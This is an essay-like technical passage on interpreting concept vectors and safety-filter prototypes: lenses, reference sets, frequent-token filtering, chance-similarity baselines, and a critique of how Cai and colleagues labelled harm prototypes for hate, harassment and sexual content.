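**Whole training examples.** Several of the text classifiers described earlier explain a prototype by its nearest training text. Cai and colleagues instead used pictures, which they embedded with CLIP's image network. For three "illegal activity" prototypes, the closest pictures showed confinement, illicit trade and vandalism, consistent with the token lists. This partly supports the lists, but Cai and colleagues showed pictures for only three prototypes in each of two categories. Using pictures avoids the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings, but someone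 still has to decide what the nearest pictures have in common.

| Reference set | Suitable when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | The vector enters a model where word embeddings do | No context |
| Unembedding matrix | The vector is part of the last internal state | Lists likely next tokens, not necessarily the content |
| Single tokens through a text encoder | The vector lies in that encoder's output space | Word pieces and ambiguous words |
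| Tokens in real sentences | The vector comes from a layer of the same model | Can return only what the sentences contain |
| Whole training examples | The same network produced the vector and the examples | The common theme is left to the reader |

### Vectors from middle layers

Many concept vectors come from the middle layers of a language model, where neither the input embeddings nor the unembedding matrix clearly applies. The model keeps a vector for each position in the text, and each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it. The model applies the unembedding matrix only to the final version. Earlier versions only need to be usable by later layers, so they can represent information differently.

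Suppose the unembedding vector for "fire" is (1, 0) and the one for "smile" is (0, 1). A middle layer represents fire as (0, 1), and the later layers rotate every vector 90 degrees clockwise, so this one becomes (1, 0) and the model correctly outputs "fire". But applying the unembedding matrix directly to the middle-layer vector gives "smile".

Zhang and colleagues note that the running vector often shares a space with the output vocabulary, because layers add to it instead of replacing it. They expect worse results for vectors taken from inside a layer, or from models whose space rotates a lot between layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the raw read-out as legible near both ends of a model and noise in the middle. In two small language models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that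 the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Such a list could look like a sensible interpretation of a concept vector but reflect only the examples used to make the vector.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey two read-outs that translate a middle-layer vector h before scoring tokens. With W as the unembedding matrix, the raw read-out and the two translated ones are:

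$$\text{raw: } Wh \qquad \text{tuned lens: } W(h + Ah + b) \qquad \text{Jacobian lens: } W\bar{J}h$$

The tuned lens learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer that make the read-out match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. When *Legible Transformers* examined how a model supplies "worst" after "best of times", the tuned lens showed the first signs of the answer six layers earlier than the raw read-out did. But because the tuned lens is trained only to match the final prediction, it may miss information that the model holds but doesn't output.

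The Jacobian lens (J-lens) of Gurnee and colleagues (2026) has no such training goal. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number at the last layer changes when a number in the middle layer changes slightly. According to *MicroLens* (2026), the J-lens uses an average Jacobian for each layer, estimated once from web text. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) says the J-lens can reveal concepts that a model passes through on the way to an answer but leaves out of the answer itself, though it warns that finding a concept this way doesn't establish that the model uses it.

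These tools were built for internal states, and a concept vector is often a difference between two states. For the tuned lens, the difference between two translated states is:

$$(h_1 + Ah_1 + b) - (h_2 + Ah_2 + b) = (I + A)(h_1 - h_2)$$

The vector b cancels in a difference, so it should be left out when translating one. Otherwise the list will contain the tokens that b promotes, regardless of the concept being studied.

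Translation doesn't always help. Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses for four combinations of image encoder and language model, and measured how often the resulting words related to the image. Translation raised the rate slightly for one combination, from 7.1% to 8.9%, and lowered it for the other three, most sharply from 34.3% to 25.2%. An unreadable list from a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that a vector has no clear meaning, because the vector may just have been compared with the wrong reference set.

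### When the measure changes the ranking

Suppose a prototype is at (1, 0), token A is at (0.9, 0.1) and token B is at (2, 2). Token A has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the prototype and a dot product of 0.9. Token B has a cosine similarity of 0.71 and a dot product of 2. So A is nearest by cosine similarity and B by dot product.

The right ranking depends on how the prototype is used. If the prototype is part of a language model's last internal state, it adds 0.9 to A's score and 2 to B's. The difference of 1.1 makes B about three times as likely relative to A as it would be without the prototype, since e^1.1 is about 3. The dot product is the right measure of the prototype's effect on the output, because the model uses it to score tokens. Cai and colleagues' system compares prompts with prototypes by cosine similarity, so A is the nearer token for their bank.

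If every token vector had length 1, both measures would give the same order. The prototype's length can't change the order, because it scales every token's dot product by the same factor.

A prototype's length matters when comparing the lists of different prototypes, because doubling it doubles all the dot products without making the nearest tokens a better description. Krojer and colleagues saw that higher scores in the unembedding read-out didn't necessarily come with more interpretable words. Cosine similarities have a fixed scale, but a similarity of 0.2 can be high in one space and low in another, and only a comparison with chance similarity can show which.

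### LatentLens and words in context

The best evidence that the reference set matters comes from LatentLens, a study by Krojer and colleagues of visual tokens rather than prototypes. A vision-language model cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector, called a visual token, and passes these vectors to a language model as if they were word embeddings. Visual tokens and prototypes are both vectors in a model's space that correspond to no vocabulary entry, but only a visual token comes from a single visible patch of a picture, so people can check whether its neighbouring words fit.

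Krojer and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models. They built nine by joining three language models to three image encoders and training only the connector, and the other six were ready-made. For LatentLens, they ran about 3 million short picture descriptions through each language model and stored token vectors from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary token at each layer. They then looked for the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to each visual token. For comparison, they also searched the input embeddings by cosine similarity and applied the unembedding read-out.

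OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the results. It saw the picture with the patch marked, along with the five nearest words, and counted the visual token as interpretable if at least one word was related to the picture. Averaged over all models and layers, the results were:

| Reference set | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| Tokens in context (LatentLens) | 68% |
| Input embeddings | 32% |
| Unembedding read-out | 24% |

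The researchers also judged 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5's judgments matched theirs in 84.4% of cases, a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The criterion was lenient, since one word in five was enough, and that word could name something elsewhere in the picture or a loosely related idea such as "luxury". The result is still far above chance. When Krojer and colleagues tested one model after only 100 of its 12,000 training steps, the rate was about 12%, which they describe as near random, and it rose to 71% by the end of training.

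The results behind these averages varied widely by layer and model. The unembedding read-out made under 25% of visual tokens interpretable in early layers, but 60–80% in the late layers of the models built on OLMo, one of the three language models. Input embeddings worked for 34–62% of visual tokens in the OLMo models and for under 20% in those built on Qwen2. LatentLens mostly worked for 60–85% in the nine models that the team built, but for only 33–35% in two of the larger ready-made ones. A researcher who tried only the unembedding matrix on an early layer would have wrongly concluded that most of these vectors had no readable meaning.

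Comparing a vector with word vectors from the same layer isn't necessarily best either. Visual tokens enter the language model at the same point as the input embeddings, but they were usually closest to word vectors from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. Krojer and colleagues found these matches only because they searched several layers at once.

Anyone adapting the method to harm prototypes would need to choose the sentences carefully. The collection needn't be huge, since a random 1% of the stored vectors worked nearly as well as the full collection in a test on three models (67% against 72%). But LatentLens can return only what its sentences contain, and captions of everyday photographs include few slurs, threats or extremist slogans. With those captions, a prototype for racist slogans might have "sign" and "lettering" as its nearest words. Posts from the platform in question would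 be a better source.

When Krojer and colleagues retrained one model with a different random seed, the share of interpretable visual tokens barely changed, but on average only 2.5 of the five nearest tokens stayed the same. The replacements had similar meanings, so someone might give both lists the same name. Retraining a bank of prototypes and comparing the lists would show which words come from the concept and which come from the particular run.

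### Why frequent words crowd the lists

The unembedding read-out often returns "the", "and" and a comma, whatever concept the vector is supposed to represent. Language models predict such tokens in almost every text, so their internal states share a component that raises the scores of frequent tokens. Averaging the internal states for many hateful posts keeps this component, along with everything else the posts share.

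In an early example, *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) wanted to make GPT-2 less toxic by removing certain directions from its weights. At layer 14 of 24, they averaged the embeddings of non-toxic sentences and applied the unembedding read-out. The top tokens were punctuation marks, "and", "the" and "in". They then subtracted the embeddings of non-toxic texts from those of matching toxic ones and extracted the main directions in which these differences varied. The top tokens for the strongest direction were slurs and swear words, and those for the second included "damn" and "stupid". The third and fourth directions gave tokens on ordinary topics, such as "disclaimer" and "nation".

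Subtracting matched texts removes the frequent-word component only if both texts contain the same amount of it. To remove the rest, Uppaal and colleagues used a form of centring that takes out everything along the average vector μ:

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot \mu}{\|\mu\|^2}\,\mu$$

This removes more than subtracting μ would. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, the first for frequent words and the second for hate, with "the" at (1, 0) and a hateful word at (0, 1). If the average μ is (4, 0) and the concept vector is (6, 2), the dot products are 6 for "the" and 2 for the hateful word. Subtracting μ leaves (2, 2), so both words score 2. The formula leaves (0, 2), so "the" scores 0 and the hateful word scores 2.

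The choice of texts to average matters. Uppaal and colleagues used only non-toxic sentences. If many of the texts had been hateful, μ would have pointed partly towards hate, and centring would have removed some of the concept along with the frequent words.

Centring makes the list easier to read, but the component it removes is still part of the vector. Uppaal and colleagues reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's output from 48% to 26.8% by editing the model with centring. Without centring, the edit also removed the frequent-word direction, and toxicity fell to 9.9%, but the model wrote nonsense. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 94.9, whereas with centring it rose only to 32.5. Someone who reads a centred list and then edits a model with the uncentred vector may therefore change much more than the list suggests.

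Researchers can centre the reference set as well. This doesn't change the order of tokens ranked by dot product, because subtracting the same vector m from every token lowers all the scores by the same amount, p · m. With cosine similarity, it can matter a great deal. Suppose a prototype lies at (0, 1), the average token embedding is (5, 0), and a token that matches the prototype perfectly apart from this average lies at (5, 1). Its cosine similarity with the prototype is only 0.2. After subtracting the average, the token lies at (0, 1) and the similarity is 1. Scores around 0.2, like the best ones in Cai and colleagues' lists, could therefore come from good matches as well as poor ones. Centring the token embeddings would be an easy way to find out, but Cai and colleagues don't mention trying it.

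A newer method removes more than one direction. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, first estimated the internal state that would make a language model predict every token at its usual frequency:

$$\hat{h} = \log(\hat{p})\,W^{+}$$

Here p̂ contains the token frequencies in a large collection of text, and W⁺ approximately reverses the unembedding step. They then used singular value decomposition to split the model's space into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies each one. They removed these directions from ĥ one at a time and measured how much the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. The largest changes came from the two ends of the order, the most and the least amplified directions. Their filter, EmbedFilter, removes both ends and keeps the middle:

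$$\Phi = V_{\text{mid}} V_{\text{mid}}^{\top}$$

The columns of V_mid are the directions to keep, and multiplying an embedding by Φ discards everything else.

Wu and colleagues showed the effect of filtering on a short passage about the logit lens. For Mistral 7B, the top six tokens before filtering were a comma, "the", "in", "a", an opening bracket and "and". After filtering, they were three versions of "hidden", plus "activation", "lens" and "activ", which fit the passage well. The improvement was less clear for Llama 3.1 8B, whose filtered list had "activations" and "representations" but also "ambre" and "sole".

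Filtering also made the embeddings more useful for tasks such as search, classification and clustering. The average score over 49 datasets rose in every setting in the main comparison, by as much as 14.1% for a small Qwen model. In one test on that model, filtering raised the average from 50.1 to 54.6. Removing only the least amplified directions raised it to 53.2, but removing only the most amplified ones lowered it to 47.5, so it isn't safe to assume that the strongest directions contain the frequent words.

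Another reason for caution is that a filter may remove common function words from one model and something quite different from another. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists the top tokens for the most amplified directions of three models. In GPT-OSS-120B, the first direction gave punctuation, "and", "the" and "for". In Gemma-2-2B, it gave English spellings from before the nineteenth century, with the long s that looks like an f.

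Filtered embeddings score better on the tasks, but those scores don't measure whether filtered lists lead to better names. The published lists also all come from a single passage. A filter that discards half the directions could also discard part of the concept, so it is safer to keep both the unfiltered and filtered lists and to be wary of a name that fits only one of them.

EmbedFilter can't be applied directly to Cai and colleagues' bank, because CLIP doesn't predict tokens and has no unembedding matrix. Their published lists don't have this problem, as none contains "the" or a comma. But they do contain hub tokens, which appear for unrelated prototypes. For example, "kaitlyn" heads lists for both "sexual" and "shocking".

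## Turning a token list into a label

Next to each token list, Cai and colleagues printed a short description of the prototype. For "junkies", "homeless", "dealers" and "poverty", for example, they wrote "Street-level poverty and drug use environments". Some descriptions only name what the tokens have in common, but others add something that isn't in the list, usually something that makes the prototype look like a better match for its category.

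The tables for harassment and hate contain both kinds. Here are eight of their rows, with a judgement of how well the tokens support each label:

| Category | Nearest tokens | Label by Cai and colleagues | Support from the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | hated (0.14), hates (0.14), hate (0.13), homophobia (0.11) | Direct verbal expressions of bias and homophobia | Good |
| Harassment | hysteria (0.17), scream (0.16), yell (0.16), rage (0.15) | Intense emotional volatility and verbal abuse | Good |
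| Hate | riot (0.16), riots (0.16), extingui (0.15), burn (0.15) | Scenes of civil disorder, protests, and arson | Good |
| Harassment | smiles (0.15), smiley (0.13), joyful (0.13), laughter (0.12) | Discomforting displays of forced friendliness | Only for someone who knows the category |
| Harassment | boardroom (0.13), conducting (0.12), offices (0.12), interviews (0.11) | Power dynamics in formal meeting environments | Only for someone who knows the category |
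| Hate | usair (0.16), ussoccer (0.14), usmnt (0.13), patriotic (0.13) | Patriotism co-opted for exclusionary narratives | Only for someone who knows the category |
| Harassment | pancra (0.17), monoxide (0.17), chauffe (0.15), attendant (0.14) | Service interactions involving drivers or staff | Very little |
| Hate | atar (0.16), halt (0.16), hayat (0.15), hated (0.15) | Morphological variations of hate-related terms | Very little |

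Almost anyone would label "hated", "hates", "hate" and "homophobia" as hate. The screaming list is nearly as clear, but calling it abuse goes a little further than the tokens do, because abuse needs a victim and the tokens only indicate shouting and strong emotion.

### Labels that depend on knowing the category

Someone who saw "smiles", "smiley", "joyful" and "laughter" without knowing the category would probably label them "happiness". None of the four words suggests force or discomfort. In the same table, "joyous", "feliz" (Spanish for happy), "ecstatic" and a laughing emoji have the label "Excessive expressiveness typical of online trolling".

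These labels have a reasonable defence. Each prototype comes from the differences between pictures of harassment and matching pictures without it, so it should represent something related to how the image generator draws harassment. A smile in such a picture could well belong to a bully, and a label that ignored the prototype's origin would lose that information.

Cai and colleagues use the labels in their tables as evidence that their prototypes capture diverse aspects of each concept. But a labeller who assumes that every list describes some aspect of harassment will come up with one for almost any list, including a list from a failed prototype, so the labels can't be evidence that the method worked. There are also more ordinary explanations for the smiles. Stable Diffusion may have drawn cheerful people when a prompt about harassment was too vague, or the smiles may have come from a few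 prompts about mocking laughter. The tokens aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The patriotic list has the same problem. "Ussoccer" and "usmnt" refer to US soccer teams, the latter being the men's national team, and "usair" is probably an airline. The tokens have the United States in common. Another hate prototype has three of the same four tokens, with "merica" in place of "usmnt", and is labeled "Heavy usage of national flags and identity markers". A one-token difference can't justify giving one list a label about displaying flags and the other a label about excluding people. A third list contains "americafirst", so a token in the list does support its label, "Slogans related to 'America First' movements".

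The label for the list that begins with "pancra", presumably a piece of "pancreas" or "pancreatic", accounts for "chauffe" and "attendant" but not for the two tokens with the highest scores. Someone who started from "pancra" and "monoxide" could just as justifiably have written "medical emergencies".

The label for "atar", "halt", "hayat" and "hated" is wrong as a description, because only "hated" is a form of "hate" ("hayat" is Turkish for "life"). But the other three tokens look a bit like "hate", which may be a clue to why they are listed. Stable Diffusion v1.4 often misspells the words it draws, and CLIP's image network responds to writing in pictures. If the prompts for this category put slogans on signs, a cluster of pictures with garbled slogans might end up near tokens that resemble the intended word. Another hate list, "fansign", "schild" (German for "sign"), "hated" and "lettering",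 is consistent with this explanation. "Misspelled writing" would be a more interesting label than the published one, but justifying it would require looking at the pictures.

### Low scores and missing lists

Cai and colleagues marked only one published list as noise, the "sexual" list headed by "natureuk", whose four scores average 0.065. The "shocking" list of "hellboy" (0.08), "pollock" (0.08), "zombies" (0.07) and "blood" (0.06) averages 0.0725, less than 0.01 higher, but has a label with three alternatives, "Stylized violence, comic art, or splatter effects".

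Perhaps they went by how well the tokens fit together instead. That would be sensible. The tokens "zombies", "walkingdead", "carnage" and "butchers" score no more than 0.09, yet they obviously belong together. But by that standard the list with "pancra" and "monoxide" should count as noise despite its top score of 0.17, and so should several lists for self-harm. One of these consists of "refused", "syrian", "cist" and "sore", with scores of 0.16 to 0.18. Neither standard reproduces the published labels. (What score an unrelated vector would get is a further problem, and the lists themselves can't settle it.)

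That self-harm list is labeled "Physical pain (sore, prick) and rejection", but "prick" isn't among its four tokens. Likewise, "dency", "burroughs", "refused" and "melancholy" are labeled "Themes of sorrow, insomnia, and bruising", although none of them refers to insomnia or bruises. Whoever wrote these labels probably had a longer list or had seen pictures. Using more evidence is fine, but readers can't check a label against tokens that the table leaves out. Cai and colleagues don't say who wrote the labels, how many people took part, what they saw or whether they knew the category.

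Some prototypes also seem to be missing from the tables. Each category has 16 prototypes, but the harassment table appears to list only 15 and the hate table only 12. The tables for shocking images, self-harm and violence look incomplete as well, so only about 95 of the 112 prototypes have a published list. The tables for "sexual" and "illegal activity" are complete. These two are discussed in detail, and one of them contains the only list marked as noise. Cai and colleagues may have left out the lists that they couldn't name. If so, 18 of the 112 prototypes (16%) have no usable label, compared with about 1% of those with published lists.

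### The evidence from pictures

The best support for the published labels comes from the pictures closest to each prototype. Cai and colleagues retrieved these pictures for three "sexual" prototypes, as well as the three "illegal activity" ones described earlier. The pictures showed explicit nudity for the prototype near "nudes" and "bare", and revealing clothes for the one near "lingerie" and "lacy".

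In both cases the tokens had already made the meaning fairly obvious. The third prototype is a better demonstration, because its tokens are "blackandwhite", "photography", "ainted" and "possession", with a top score of only 0.13. From the tokens alone, a careful labeller could write "black-and-white photography" without mentioning sex. The published label is "Black and white artistic nude photography". Cai and colleagues describe the retrieved pictures as stylised and implicitly sexual, which gives some reason for adding "artistic nude".

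They showed no pictures for harassment or hate, where the labels most need support, and described the collection they searched only as "dataset images". The choice of collection matters a lot because in one made up mostly of harassment scenes, even a prototype for plain happiness would retrieve the more cheerful harassment scenes. A mixed collection would be more informative. If the prototype near "smiles" retrieved wedding photographs from it, the label about forced friendliness would look doubtful, whereas pictures of people laughing at someone in tears would make it much more plausible.

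### Why graffiti is there

Five of the 16 "illegal activity" prototypes fall under the heading "Vandalism", with nearest tokens such as "graffiti", "spraying" and "urbanart". Cai and colleagues attribute this to Stable Diffusion's training data. People online often associate graffiti with vandalism and property damage, so captions often describe it as illegal, and the model learned the association.

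That may be true, but it's a claim about the cause of a prototype, and it needs different evidence from a claim about its content. The label "graffiti" is among the best supported in the bank, with a high top score and several near-synonyms below it. Supporting the explanation would require a count of how often captions in the training data connect graffiti with crime, which Cai and colleagues don't report.

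The graffiti could instead come from their own prompts. If some of the templates for illegal activity mentioned spray-painting a wall, the pictures would contain graffiti regardless of the captions in the training data. Graffiti also looks unlike a drug deal or a burglary, so k-means would easily put it in its own clusters. Counting the prompts that mention graffiti would be the natural first check, because it is much easier than searching the training data.

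The heading "Vandalism" also adds a judgement. "Mural", "wallart", "colourful" and "paint" apply equally well to a commissioned painting on the side of a school. One of the five prototypes has the label "Artistic materials focusing on paint and palettes". A more neutral heading such as "wall painting" would leave open whether the prototype distinguishes legal from illegal painting.

### A procedure for labelling

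Most of these problems come from giving a single label several jobs. It has to describe the tokens, connect them to the category and sometimes explain how they got there. A better procedure would keep these apart:

1. Fix the evidence beforehand. Every list has the same number of tokens, with their scores, and the published table contains everything the labellers saw.
2. Remove the category names and shuffle the lists from all the categories together.
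3. Have at least two people label every list without consulting each other.
4. Name only what most of the tokens share, and record which tokens the label doesn't cover.
5. Offer "no label" as an ordinary answer. People who must give a name will usually find one.
6. Reveal the category only after the labels are final, and write any interpretation in a separate column.

Applied to five of the lists from Cai and colleagues, the result might look like this:

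| Nearest tokens | Label | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| hysteria, scream, yell, rage | Shouting and rage | Possibly verbal abuse |
| smiles, smiley, joyful, laughter | Smiling and laughter | Mockery, forced friendliness or an accident of the training pictures |
| usair, ussoccer, usmnt, patriotic | The United States, especially its football teams | Possibly nationalism |
| pancra, monoxide, chauffe, attendant | No label | None |
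| nollywood, nigerians, blackhistorymonth, farrakhan | Nigeria and Black public life | Possibly racial bias in the bank |

Hiding the category makes some token lists harder to label. "Strip" is ambiguous on its own, and knowing that the prototype belongs to "sexual" makes one meaning much more likely. A labeller who doesn't know the category will sometimes give up on a list they would otherwise have understood correctly. But the category can be added to the interpretation column afterwards. If the labeller knows it from the start, nobody can later work out how much of the label came from the tokens.

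Two labellers also need a way to measure their agreement. Suppose they go through 20 lists. Both find a label for 12 lists, both answer "no label" for 4, and they split on the other 4, with each naming two lists that the other rejected. They agree on 80% of the lists about whether a label is possible. However, each of them named 14 of the 20 lists, so two people who named 70% of lists at random would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

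$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.52 is only moderate, so the 80% figure made the agreement look stronger than it was.

Scoring whether two labels mean the same thing is harder, because "smiling" and "happiness" are different words that can describe much the same list. One option is to give a third person the labels and lists separately and ask them to pair each label with a different list. Random guessing gets one match right on average, however many lists there are. With the published hate labels, this person would probably mix up the two lists about American football and patriotism, which would suggest that the labels are more specific than the evidence supports.

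People who agree on a label have read the token list in the same way, but they could all be wrong about what the prototype matches. Everyone who sees "smiles" and "joyful" will think of happiness, whether or not the prototype responds to happy pictures.

### What reading by hand is good for

At a minute per token list, one person could label all 112 prototypes in under two hours, and two careful labellers would still finish within a day. They need no labelled test data, and once someone has computed the similarities, they don't need the model either.

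The more important advantage is that people notice things they weren't looking for. An automatic detector that counts inappropriate pictures can only show whether the system removed them. A keyword search finds only the keywords somebody thought of, and nobody checking a "hate" filter would have thought to search for "ussoccer".

The list with "nollywood", Nigeria's film industry, is the most worrying example. It belongs to a "shocking" prototype, and the other tokens are "nigerians", "blackhistorymonth" and "farrakhan", after Louis Farrakhan, who leads the Nation of Islam. Cai and colleagues labelled it "Activism and racially charged imagery" and put it under political controversy, but the tokens could also mean that a filter for shocking pictures has a prototype for Black people. The scores are only 0.06 to 0.09, so the list may mean nothing. Checking which prompts come close to this prototype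 would take a few minutes, but the published label gives readers no reason to do it.

They were more candid about a "sexual" prototype with the tokens "kaitlyn", "paige", "lingerie" and "anushkasharma" (the name of an Indian actress), which they labelled "Specific influencer aesthetics (Dataset bias)". The label goes beyond the tokens, but it alerts readers that a prototype for sexual content lies close to women's names, which the bank's designers surely didn't intend.

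Reading token lists manually is slow when the bank is large. The largest version of PRISM, Ley and colleagues' language model, has 16,384 prototypes. At a minute each, one person would need 273 hours, or almost seven working weeks, to label them all, and adding a second labeller would double the total hours.

### Names written by language models

Ley and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, name each prototype. They gave it the tokens that the prototype makes most likely and summaries of training passages that activate the prototype strongly, and it wrote a short name and a description. After inspecting the descriptions, the team drew up a small set of broad categories. The same model then assigned each prototype a category, a grammatical role and, where one applied, a more specific subject tag.

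The passages can help make a label more precise. One prototype is named "psychological concepts", and its top tokens are "purpose", "belonging", "ownership", "identity" and "achievement". Both passages that Ley and colleagues highlight for it stop just after "a sense of", so the prototype seems to represent words that can complete that phrase. This is much more specific than its name, and would be hard to guess from the tokens alone.

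Other names are too broad in the same way. The prototype "place-name completion" favours "Francisco", "Diego", "Antonio", "Jose" and "Bernardino", and its sample passage ends with "San". The name would also cover "York" after "New", but nothing in the published evidence suggests that the prototype does. The prototype "scientific nouns" favours "waves", "fields" and "radiation" after "electromagnetic". The language model named the type of word that comes next and left out the context that makes it likely, even though it had that context.

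These cards are also among the easier ones in the bank. Ley and colleagues picked one from each broad family and preferred cards whose tokens and passages visibly agreed. They describe the names as lightweight summaries of surface behaviour, meant for navigating the bank, and that description seems about right.

To find all the prototypes for sexual content, Ley and colleagues compared each prototype's top tokens with a list of keywords instead of relying on the prototypes' names. This flagged 86 prototypes, or 0.52% of the bank. Keyword matching is a crude way to turn a token list into a label, and it predictably produced false positives. Some of the 86 concerned gender or demographic groups in general. One of them, "Explorations of gender and sexuality", matched on words including "woman", "female", "transgender" and "lesbian". A person reading that list would probably have asked whether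 it belonged with pornography. Ley and colleagues acknowledge the false positives and suggest human review of the flagged prototypes, which for 86 lists would take an hour or two. For large banks, it seems sensible to use software to narrow thousands of prototypes down to a few dozen and have people read those.

Researchers now automate more of the process. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one language-model agent coordinates two others. One of the two extracts features, which are directions in a model's internal space, and finds the ones that mark each category of text. The other explains them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, also names features automatically. It writes a short summary of the examples that activate a feature most strongly and generates a name from it. It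 uses descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such features, only to cross-check the result. Like Ley and colleagues, it warns against reading too much into the names, which it calls "brief interpretability anchors".

An automated labeller can follow most of the procedure above. Hiding the category from a model is easier than hiding it from people, since the designers only have to leave it out of the prompt. Two runs of the same model are a poor substitute for two labellers, though, because they will probably interpret the tokens in similar ways. The option to answer "no label" needs even more emphasis, since language models are very good at finding a theme that connects four unrelated words.

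### Naming a classifier's categories from sentences

*Label Forensics* (Du, Yang et al., 2025) presents a more elaborate method, which works from whole sentences and also scores the candidate names. It aims to work out what the labels of an undocumented text classifier mean when the classifier returns only "label 0" or "label 1". The method has no access to the classifier's vectors, so it can't list nearest tokens.

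They first take words from WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning, and have a language model write a sentence for each. The classifier sorts the sentences by label. For labels that attract few sentences, they add related words, paraphrases and a collection of harmful texts. Next they look for the sentences that best represent each label, using the score:

$$R(s) = \alpha(s) + \lambda \cos(z, c_y) + \gamma\left(1 - \max_{y' \neq y} \cos(z, c_{y'})\right)$$

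Here z is the embedding of sentence s, c_y is the average embedding of the sentences that share its label y, and c_y' is the average for another label. The last two terms favour sentences that are typical of their own label and unlike those with other labels. The first term, α, measures how robust the label is. A second model adds random noise to the sentence's embedding and turns it back into text to produce a variant of the sentence. α is the largest amount of noise at which a set share of the variants, for example 70%, still get the same label.

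A language model then reads the best sentences and proposes short descriptions. To choose among them, Du and colleagues use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The score of a description d is the share of the selected sentences S that entail it:

$$H(d) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[f(s, d) \geq 0.6\right]$$

The function f is the entailment model's confidence, and the bracket equals 1 if the confidence is at least 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If 17 of 20 sentences entail "joy" and 5 entail "surprise", the scores are 0.85 and 0.25, so the label is "joy".

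Du and colleagues tried this on five classifiers whose purpose they knew:

| Classifier | True label | Inferred names |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Joy | joy, cheerfulness |
| Emotion | Neutral | standards, balance |
| Sentiment | Very negative | theft, fraud |
| Spam | Not spam | brightness, cleanliness |
| Spam | Spam | irrationality, trustlessness |
| Jailbreak detection | Harmless prompt | brightness, relaxation |
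| Jailbreak detection | Jailbreak | fulfillment, prerequisites |
| Toxicity | Toxic | irrationality, harm |

The names for emotions are mostly good, except for the neutral class. The names for the other tasks are much worse than Du and colleagues suggest. A reader who saw "fulfillment, prerequisites" would not guess that the label marks attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, though the paper calls the jailbreak names less precise but still informative. "Irrationality" appears for both spam and toxic text, and "brightness" for both ordinary email and harmless prompts.

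Du and colleagues generated 100 new sentences for each label from the region they had reconstructed, and the classifier gave them that label 92.24% of the time. This headline figure shows that the sentences represent the classifier's behaviour well, but it doesn't measure how well the names fit. The weak step is turning the sentences into words, and they don't report the entailment scores of the names they chose.

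Some of the odd names may be partly accurate. A classifier has to label every sentence, including those unrelated to its task. If a jailbreak detector happens to classify sentences about prerequisites as jailbreaks, "prerequisites" describes part of what it does, even though its makers didn't intend it.

The entailment score also rewards vagueness. Sentences about anger, fear and sadness could all entail "negative emotion", so this description might score higher for the anger label than "anger" does. Subtracting the share of other labels' sentences that entail the description would help. If "negative emotion" scores 0.95 for the anger label and 0.60 for the other labels, the difference is 0.35. If "anger" scores 0.85 and 0.10, the difference is 0.75, so the more useful name ranks higher. The same correction would suit prototype banks, where a name like "conflict" could fit half the lists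 for harassment, hate and violence.

Du and colleagues also examined a classifier from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that had two labels and no documentation. The sentences for label 0 were mostly critical, such as one about a company's nasty treatment of its employees, and those for label 1 were mostly favourable, so Du and colleagues concluded that it was a sentiment classifier. To check this, they compared the sentences for each label with those from the five known classifiers. Label 1 was closest to "very positive", with a cosine similarity of 0.32, but "anger" came next at 0.28. These scores are weak support for the conclusion. The sentences themselves are more convincing, because the difference in tone is clear after reading a few of them.

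## Why a plausible label can be wrong

The nearest tokens to Cai and colleagues' hate and harassment prototypes mostly have cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.17. Whether those values are high depends on how similar a meaningless vector would be to its nearest tokens in the same vocabulary. Cai and colleagues don't report this baseline, but it can be roughly estimated from geometry alone.

### Similarity by chance

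The version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 768 dimensions and 49,408 tokens. Take a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction, and turn the axes so that some token lies along the first one. The cosine similarity between the two is then simply the vector's first coordinate. The squares of all 768 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/768, and the standard deviation of a coordinate is:

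$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.036$$

A typical unrelated token scores within a few hundredths of zero, but a nearest-token list shows only the tokens with the highest of 49,408 scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest is about 4.2 standard deviations above the average, so the top token for a random vector would score about 0.15 and the next three about 0.14.

The average top score is 0.15 in the published hate lists and 0.14 in the harassment lists. By this estimate, they score no better than lists for random vectors.

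The estimate assumes that tokens are spread evenly in every direction, but real embeddings aren't. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, ran 5,000 captions through CLIP's text network and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51, where an even spread would give about 0. The caption embeddings lie in a narrow cone. If single-token embeddings do too, they share a large component and differ only in the remainder, which is about 70% of each vector's length. The top score for a random vector would then be about 0.7 × 0.15, or 0.11, give or take 0.03 depending on the vector's direction relative to the shared component.

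The published lists also suggest a baseline below 0.15. Seven of the 95 have a top score under 0.10, which would almost never happen if the tokens were evenly spread. But prototypes aren't random directions either. If pictures and tokens vary mostly along the same few hundred directions, unrelated pairs will score higher than calculated. The 0.15 figure is therefore a reason to measure the baseline, but it can't replace the measurement.

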